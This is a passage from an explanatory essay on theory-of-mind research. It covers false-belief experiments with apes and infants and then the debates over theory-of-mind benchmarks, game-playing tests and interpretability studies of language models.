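Later experiments replaced the dominant ape with a human competitor in a booth. Chimpanzees could reach for food through a clear tunnel, where the competitor would see their arm, or an opaque one. They used the opaque tunnel more, though they could not see the competitor from either. When the competitor put her head between her knees and would look up only if she heard something, they preferred a tunnel with a silent door to one with a noisy door. Call and Tomasello stress that the chimpanzees did this from the first trials, so they could not have learned it during the experiment, as Woodruff and Premack's animals might have done.

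Results about goals changed in the same direction. Chimpanzees left sooner when a person was unwilling to give them food than when he tried and failed, though his movements were much the same. Chimpanzees raised by humans were more likely to copy a man who switched on a light with his foot when his hands were free than when he was carrying a heavy bucket. Call and Tomasello point out that a rule for predicting people's behavior cannot explain this second result, because it does not specify what the ape itself should do.

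Hare, Call and Tomasello also used the food contest to test for false belief. In some trials the dominant chimpanzee did not see the food being hidden, so she did not know where it was. In others she saw it hidden but missed a later move, so she was wrong about where it was. A subordinate that understood this mistake would expect its rival to go to the wrong place, and could safely take the food. The subordinates distinguished a rival who knew where the food was from one who did not, but they did no better with a mistaken rival than with an ignorant one.

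A different contest, in which food was hidden in buckets, gave the same pattern. Six-year-old children took account of both ignorance and false belief in their competitor, while chimpanzees treated a mistaken competitor as merely ignorant. Apes had also failed a non-verbal version of the Maxi test that five-year-olds passed. In 2008 Call and Tomasello therefore answered Premack and Woodruff's question with "a definite yes" if a theory of mind includes understanding goals, perception and knowledge, but said the answer might be no if it means understanding false beliefs.

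The positive half of this verdict is well supported, but it still faces Povinelli's problem. Call and Tomasello reply that there is no evidence the apes ever learned the behaviour rules a sceptic would need. They also argue that anyone who consistently explains such results by behaviour rules must deny that human infants understand goals or seeing, because many of the ape experiments copy experiments on infants. This is a good argument against judging apes and infants by different standards, but a consistent sceptic could accept the conclusion about infants too.

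### King Kong in the haystack

By then, infants had apparently passed tests of false belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed two-year-olds films of an agent with a mistaken belief about where an object was, and recorded where the children looked before the agent reached for it. This measure, called anticipatory looking, requires no questions or instructions, so it is closer than the Maxi test to the spontaneous behaviour Dennett had wanted.

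*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) adapted these films for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, adding violence to hold the apes' attention. A person in a King Kong suit hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks, and the man fetched a stick to hit him back. Each ape first saw two films in which the man knew where King Kong was and struck the right haystack. In the test film, King Kong left while the man was out of sight. The man came back and walked towards the midpoint between the haystacks, and the film ended before he struck either. An eye-tracker recorded which haystack the ape looked at first. In a second experiment, King Kong stole the man's stone and hid it under one of two boxes.

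The test film had two versions. In both, King Kong hid in one haystack, for example the left one, then moved to the right one and finally ran off. In the first version, the man saw the move but went away before King Kong ran off, so he should look on the right. In the second, he saw King Kong hide on the left but went away before the move, so he should look on the left. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place would be wrong in the first version, and one that always looked at the last would be wrong in the second. Since King Kong had gone by the end of both, the apes also couldn't get the right answer from knowing where he really was.

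Of the 40 apes that watched the haystack film, 30 looked at one of the haystacks while the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he should have thought King Kong was. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In the experiment with boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct one, which would happen by chance about one time in sixty. The 29 apes that took part in both experiments did clearly better than chance overall.

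The supporting data are less clear. When Krupenye and colleagues showed the haystack film to the same apes again, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, not a significant difference. In another follow-up, King Kong did the searching, and most apes looked at neither haystack, perhaps because they were staring at King Kong. Even in the introductory films, where the man knew the truth, the apes' tendency to look first at the right place was not significant. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that some apes needed those films to learn what to expect.

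### Green shirts and white screens

Heyes proposed that the apes may not have been thinking about the man. He wore a bright green shirt in the film with the boxes, and when the shirt reappeared, it might have reminded the apes of the box where the stone had been when they last saw the shirt. She called such processes "submentalizing" and suggested remaking the film with shapes instead of actors.

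Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, replaced the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of them looked first at the one that Heyes's account predicts. Because 14 of 22 is not significantly better than chance, they concluded that the kind of reminders Heyes proposed could not explain the original result. But 14 is only three fewer than the 17 of 22 in the original, and in the version where the stone moved after the agent had left, the two results were nearly identical (8 of 11 with shapes, 9 of 12 with the man). The better evidence against Heyes is that far fewer apes looked at either box when no agent was present. Another study, *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, supports the assumption that the apes did not take the semicircle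 for an agent.

The apes might still have been following the rule that agents search where they last saw things, which Krupenye and colleagues had admitted could explain the results of any test of this type. To test this possibility, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the film with a version of Heyes's goggles. They showed 47 apes a white cloth screen, which was opaque for about half of them and translucent from close up for the others. The two kinds of screen looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the man hides behind such a screen while King Kong moves the stone and takes it away. Only apes that had found the screen opaque should expect the man to be mistaken.

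The two groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first, but they did differ in how long they looked at each box during the six seconds while the man was reaching. Kano and colleagues subtracted the time spent looking at the other box from the time spent on the correct one and divided by the total, so a score of 1 means looking only at the correct box and 0 means no preference. The apes that knew the screen as opaque scored well above 0, and the apes that knew it as translucent did not.

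| Film | First look at the predicted place | First look at the other place |
|---|---|---|
| Haystacks (Krupenye and colleagues, 2016) | 20 | 10 |
| Haystacks, same apes again | 19 | 12 |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 |
| Boxes with shapes instead of actors (2017) | 14 | 8 |
| Boxes with a screen known to be opaque (Kano and colleagues) | 7 | 6 |

The switch from first looks to looking time weakens the result, since first looks were the main measure in 2016. But Kano and colleagues had recorded both from the start, and they note that looking time has given more consistent results in people too. If the result holds, it counts against the simple behaviour rule, because the two groups saw the same actions but expected different things. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate rule could still explain the result. The apes might have learned only whether the screen blocks a line of sight, and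 expect agents to search the last place they had a clear view of.

### Do the looking tests replicate?

The infant study on which the ape films were based has not replicated well. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds, and two of the original authors took part. Only about half the children looked to the correct place even when the agent knew the truth, and those who seemed to anticipate her actions stopped doing so when she had a false belief. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in a register of replications, records this attempt and two others as failures.

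These failures remove one of the main reasons for thinking that two-year-olds understand belief. They do not show that two-year-olds lack this understanding, because a film that does not get children to predict what a well-informed agent will do cannot test whether they understand a mistaken one.

Kano and colleagues note that people in the earlier attempts often did well when the agent had watched the object move to its last hiding place, but badly when the agent had missed that move. We would expect this if people were simply looking at the last place the object had been. Kano and colleagues therefore used only the version in which the agent missed the move in their screen experiment, and their apes still looked longer at the correct box. The result held when they left out the apes that had already seen that version in 2016. This is the best evidence that the ape result is repeatable, but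 it comes from eleven animals and largely the same team.

Another experiment measured what apes do instead of where they look. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, David Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) had an object moved from one box to another, either in front of a man or behind his back. The man then struggled to open the first box. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the object, and a helpful ape should open the second box. If he saw it, he must want something else. The apes as a group helped differently in the two cases. But an ape could do this by recognising that the man doesn't know where his object is, without attributing to him a belief that it is in the first box.

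### Where the title question stands

Most of the experimental evidence now suggests that the answer to Premack and Woodruff's question is yes for goals, seeing and knowing, but researchers still have the old dispute over new evidence on these simpler states. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often when their human partner has not seen where it is. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replied that the warm-up trials had taught the bonobos that a partner who saw the food being hidden would hand it over without any pointing, so they may have carried on not pointing when the partner had watched. Tauzin cites Dennett's 1978 requirement that the situation be new to the animal.

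Where the apes looked suggests that they understand false beliefs, but nobody has yet ruled out a simpler explanation. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that infants keep track of where an agent last encountered an object, without representing what the agent believes about it. That ability would be enough to pass every film with haystacks or boxes, but not to predict that someone will bite into a wax banana, because that mistake is about what the object is, not where it is. Kano and colleagues propose testing apes on this kind of mistake next. Such a test would also require an ape to remember which hidden thing is which, and *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, a 2025 study of the bonobo Kanzi, suggests that at least one ape could.

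## How has the 1978 question shaped the testing of machines?

AI researchers have borrowed the title of the 1978 article almost word for word. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of tests for language models, asks "Do large language models have a theory of mind?", and *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) applies the question to a task that involves persuading someone. Researchers often cite Premack and Woodruff to define the term, but take their tests from the psychologists who later worked with children. They also have the same argument about simpler explanations. *ToMBench* raises the possibility that the models are like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's movements.

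One early machine version used no language. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a neural network watched simulated agents move around a grid, learned to predict what they would do next, and then took a version of the Sally-Anne test. According to Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues' *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), "theory of mind" in this branch of AI generally means the ability to predict what another agent will do. Researchers mostly don't care whether the prediction comes from a model of the agent's mental state. This definition drops the attribution of mental states that Premack and Woodruff required, which also removes Povinelli's problem, because a system that followed a behaviour rule would count as having a theory of mind if it predicted well enough.

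### Popcorn labelled as chocolate

Researchers returned to story-based tests with language models, which can read. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. A 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which Kosinski compared to the performance of a child of three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70%, like a six-year-old, and the newest model, GPT-3.5, solved 90%. Nobody had designed these models to attribute beliefs, but Kosinski suggested that the ability could emerge as a by-product of learning to predict text, since people write so much about characters with different beliefs.

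In half of the tasks, somebody moves an object, as in the story about Maxi. In the other half, a container has the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and reads the label. The model then has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to two of these stories. The changes should have reversed the answers, but GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the old ones.

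| | Original story | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Sam cannot see inside | Clear plastic, so the contents are visible |
| Contents and label | Popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | Popcorn, labelled "chocolate" |
| What Sam does | Finds the bag and reads the label | Finds the bag and reads the label |
| What Sam should believe is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Probability of GPT-3.5 answering "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |
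| Probability of GPT-3.5 answering "popcorn" | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 also answered "chocolate" when Sam could not read (98%) and when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97%). In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But it gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would think so too.

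Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, we suspect it has memorised the answers.

Kosinski's revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), replied that a few chosen failures do not show how often a model fails, and that a model might get the clear bag wrong because it does not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this by changing the story a little at a time. Models often missed the inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. But that inference is arguably part of theory of mind, and the chimpanzees that reached for food through the opaque tunnel instead of the clear one seem to have made a similar inference.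 Transparency also cannot explain the errors about Mark, since nothing in his story is transparent. Ullman's wording may partly explain those errors, because his version says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which hints that something did.

The revised paper also added true-belief controls, versions of each story in which the character has no reason to be wrong. Kosinski credits other scholars with pointing out that one can pass a false-belief test just by assuming the character is mistaken. Harman's two pots had already shown the need for such controls.

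To solve a task, a model now had to answer 16 prompts correctly, covering the original story, three controls and a reversed version of each. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and to 20% with the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. This scoring is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of getting each prompt right, independently of the others, would solve fewer than one task in five. GPT-3.5 may therefore have answered most prompts correctly, though Ullman's examples show that some of its errors were close to certain rather than random.

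### Familiar stories

Sarah may have relied on associations from ten years of testing, but she had not seen the answers beforehand. The story of Maxi and the chocolate is widespread on the internet, along with its solution, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) it is likely to be in most models' training data. A model's correct answer to it is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

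Kosinski tried to avoid this problem by having an assistant write new stories in August 2021 and testing models trained on text collected before September 2021. A new story can still have a familiar plot, but Kosinski argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised solution to the controls. That argument is reasonable for GPT-4, which passed most of the controls, but weak for GPT-3.5, which did not.

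For *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) wrote a program that generates new stories and sets what each character sees. It generates questions about the characters' minds and, as a control like Zaitchik's photograph test, questions about the state of the world. Most models answered the questions about the world more accurately. Some models reasoned better about a person than about an inanimate object, which suggests that they were not treating everything in the story alike. But most stories are about people, so the models may simply have had more practice reasoning about them.

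Publishing a test also makes it less useful. Ullman declined to provide a systematic generator of altered stories because developers could train models on its output, and he apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling the published examples too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call the problem "training away". If a company keeps adding failed questions to a model's training, the score rises while the model's method stays the same, and outsiders cannot tell. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend testing models that developers release openly in a fixed form.

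### What does the prompt ask for?

Bennett complained that nobody could be sure what Sarah took her task to be, and it is similarly unclear what task a language model is performing when it responds to a prompt. GPT-3.5 had to continue a story, and someone who writes about a mislabeled bag usually wants a character to believe the label. "Chocolate" may therefore have been a likely continuation even where it was a bad account of what Sam would believe.

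Ullman also found by accident that an extra space in the story had apparently changed GPT-3.5's answer. Ullman first reported that, when the bag was transparent, the model wrongly preferred "chocolate" on a prompt about what Sam loves eating. That version of the story had two spaces before one of its sentences. With a single space, GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%.

Hu and colleagues describe other ways wording can mislead. People watching a puppet show can pick out what matters, but in a written story every detail seems to be there for a reason. If the text points out that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a clear bag, a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Training models to be cooperative may make them more likely to read too much into such details. Altered stories also tend to be more complicated, which adds demands unrelated to understanding minds, as Bloom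 and German said of the children's test. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did even worse.

All of this supports Dennett's advice against verbal questions. But according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), Heyes has argued that only tests that use language can show a real understanding of false belief.

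Kosinski had GPT-4 complete a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag. It answered "popcorn" and then, without being asked, described her surprise that the label was wrong. That addition is the nearest thing to a squeal from the Punch and Judy audience. But stories about wrong labels often include surprise, so one would have to check whether GPT-4 leaves it out when Sam has already looked inside.

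### Always playing rock

Riemer and colleagues recommend judging machines by how they act, much as Bennett proposed for apes. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them.

In their simplest experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, predicted that move correctly 97% of the time but hardly used its predictions. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. Llama 2 averaged 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, about the same as a player choosing at random. If it had played the move that beat its prediction each round, it would have averaged only 0.05 points less than perfect play.

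This is also awkward for Bennett's proposal. An observer who saw only the moves would conclude that Llama 2 could not predict what its opponent would do. A version of DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason step by step, had the reverse problem. It fell short by only 0.07 points per round, but when asked to predict the opponent's move, it was right only 64% of the time. It also played badly against opponents that responded to its moves. We assume that people's actions match their predictions, but with these models neither could be reliably inferred from the other.

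Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used more sophisticated opponents and compared 2,099 language-model players with 251 people. In one game, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, and a computer program playing the employer decides whether to inspect, taking into account what the employee is likely to expect. GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned about as much as people did. In rock, paper, scissors, the opponents reasoned at three different depths, and GPT-5 adjusted to each and scored higher than people did. Sohail and colleagues had renamed the moves J, Q and Z because models are biased when they play the familiar version.

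A good score in such a game does not always come from good predictions. Some older models earned more in the employee game when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice and then used that prediction to select the best reply. Yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. It therefore helps that Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of different reasoning strategies to the players' choices. These can show whether a player's choices resemble those of someone who expects to influence the opponent or someone who just repeats what has worked before. Such findings are still inferences from behaviour, as they would be for an ape.

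### Looking inside the model

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arises because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm whenever it detects a red dot, but this would not show that the robot recognises itself.

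Researchers can investigate a language model's computation directly, which nobody could do with Sarah, the chimpanzee in the 1978 paper. They can record the numbers the model calculates between reading a story and answering, replace some of them, and see how the answer changes.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must identify what Carla believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model, Llama 3 70B, labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. It first identifies the answer as the second drink, then looks back to find that this drink is coffee.

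To test this, they ran the model on another story, in which the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied part of the model's internal state from that story into the one about Bob and Carla. If the copied part represented the drink itself, the answer should change to "tea". If it represented only "the first drink", the answer should change to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying from the middle layers of the network (34 to 52) consistently produced "beer". Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

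Another experiment concerned what the characters could see. If the story says that Bob cannot observe Carla, the model answers "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. When Prakash and colleagues copied in the internal state from a version of the story where he could observe her, the model named the drink. The model's internal state therefore contains some record of who can see whom, and its answers about belief depend on that record.

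This evidence is more direct than any we have about apes, but it covers a narrow ability. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results show how it succeeds but not how often. A character who cannot see the other's drink is ignorant rather than mistaken, and the chimpanzees in the food contests also coped with an ignorant rival. The stories also state who can observe whom, which an ape has to work out from screens and lines of sight. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with BigToM, a set of stories by other researchers.

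It is also unclear whether the mechanism has much to do with minds. Prakash and colleagues relate it to how models generally track objects and their properties, and warn against treating it as evidence of conscious reasoning. But a model could still use a general mechanism to attribute beliefs, just as people presumably use ordinary memory to keep track of what Sally saw.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes components more specific to belief. A model may correctly state that New Jersey hosted the 2026 World Cup final but make errors when reasoning about someone who believes otherwise. In two families of open models, the study found "belief heads", small parts of the network involved in separating facts about the world from what people believe. It also used a simple classifier to identify the kind of question being asked, and amplified the matching head while the model answered.

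### Should the models get credit?

There is a strong case that the models have a theory of mind by Premack and Woodruff's standard, which did not require the theory to be accurate. GPT-4 changed its answers about belief when small changes to a story required it, GPT-5 did better than people against opponents that adapted to it, and Llama 3 answers using an internal record of what a character could see. If the looking times of eleven apes are serious evidence about false belief, these results should be taken seriously too. Kosinski, drawing on Turing and Dennett among others, adds that machines that behave as if they had a theory of mind matter in practice, even to people who deny that the machines have one.

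Ullman answers that we can trust a test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it. Children hear far less language than a model reads, and we have reason to think that children and models work differently. We may ignore a recorded "have a nice day", although it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. Bennett, by contrast, was sometimes inclined to think that the right behaviour would be enough.

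Other evidence supports Ullman's caution. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small models could learn to score well on such tests even as their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. Prakash and colleagues' experiments suggest, however, that a model can track beliefs without writing about them. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a model usually reads the whole story, so it can be hard to tell whether an answer reflects a character's belief or the model's own knowledge. In its experiments, GPT-4 often ignored what the people involved believed when it had to choose an action instead of explaining what somebody meant.

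Combining Bennett's demand for variety with Prakash and colleagues' method could help settle the matter. Researchers could alter a model's record of what Bob saw, then ask the model where Bob will look, what he will tell a friend and what would surprise him. If one alteration changed all the answers in the way a change in a single belief would, it would be hard to argue that the model had a separate behaviour rule for each.
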